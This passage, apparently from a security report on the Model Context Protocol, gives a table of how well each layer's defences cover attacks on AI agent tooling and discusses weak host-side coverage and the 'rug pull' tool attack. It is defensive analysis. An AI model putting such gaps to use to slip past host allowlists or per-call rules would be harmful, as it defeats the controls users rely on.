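| Registry and supply chain | 6 | 100% | 26% |
| Server | 6 | 50% | 24% |
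| Model | 9 | 44% | 16% |
| Host application | 13 | 38% | 14% |
| Client library | 11 | 36% | 12% |
| Network connection | 4 | 50% | 8% |

These figures reflect what each defence is designed to do, not how often it works. They are also rough. ToolHive, a system for deploying servers, has the 100% figure, but the study's attack-by-attack table shows no defence covering all six registry attacks.

The weak coverage of the host application matters most for the limits in this section, because frozen lists, allowlists and per-call rules usually run in what users call the client, which is the host and the client library together. *MCP-DPT* describes the host as the last programmable control point before a tool runs. Its example is the rug pull, which the host has to contain because the registry reviews tools too early to catch it.
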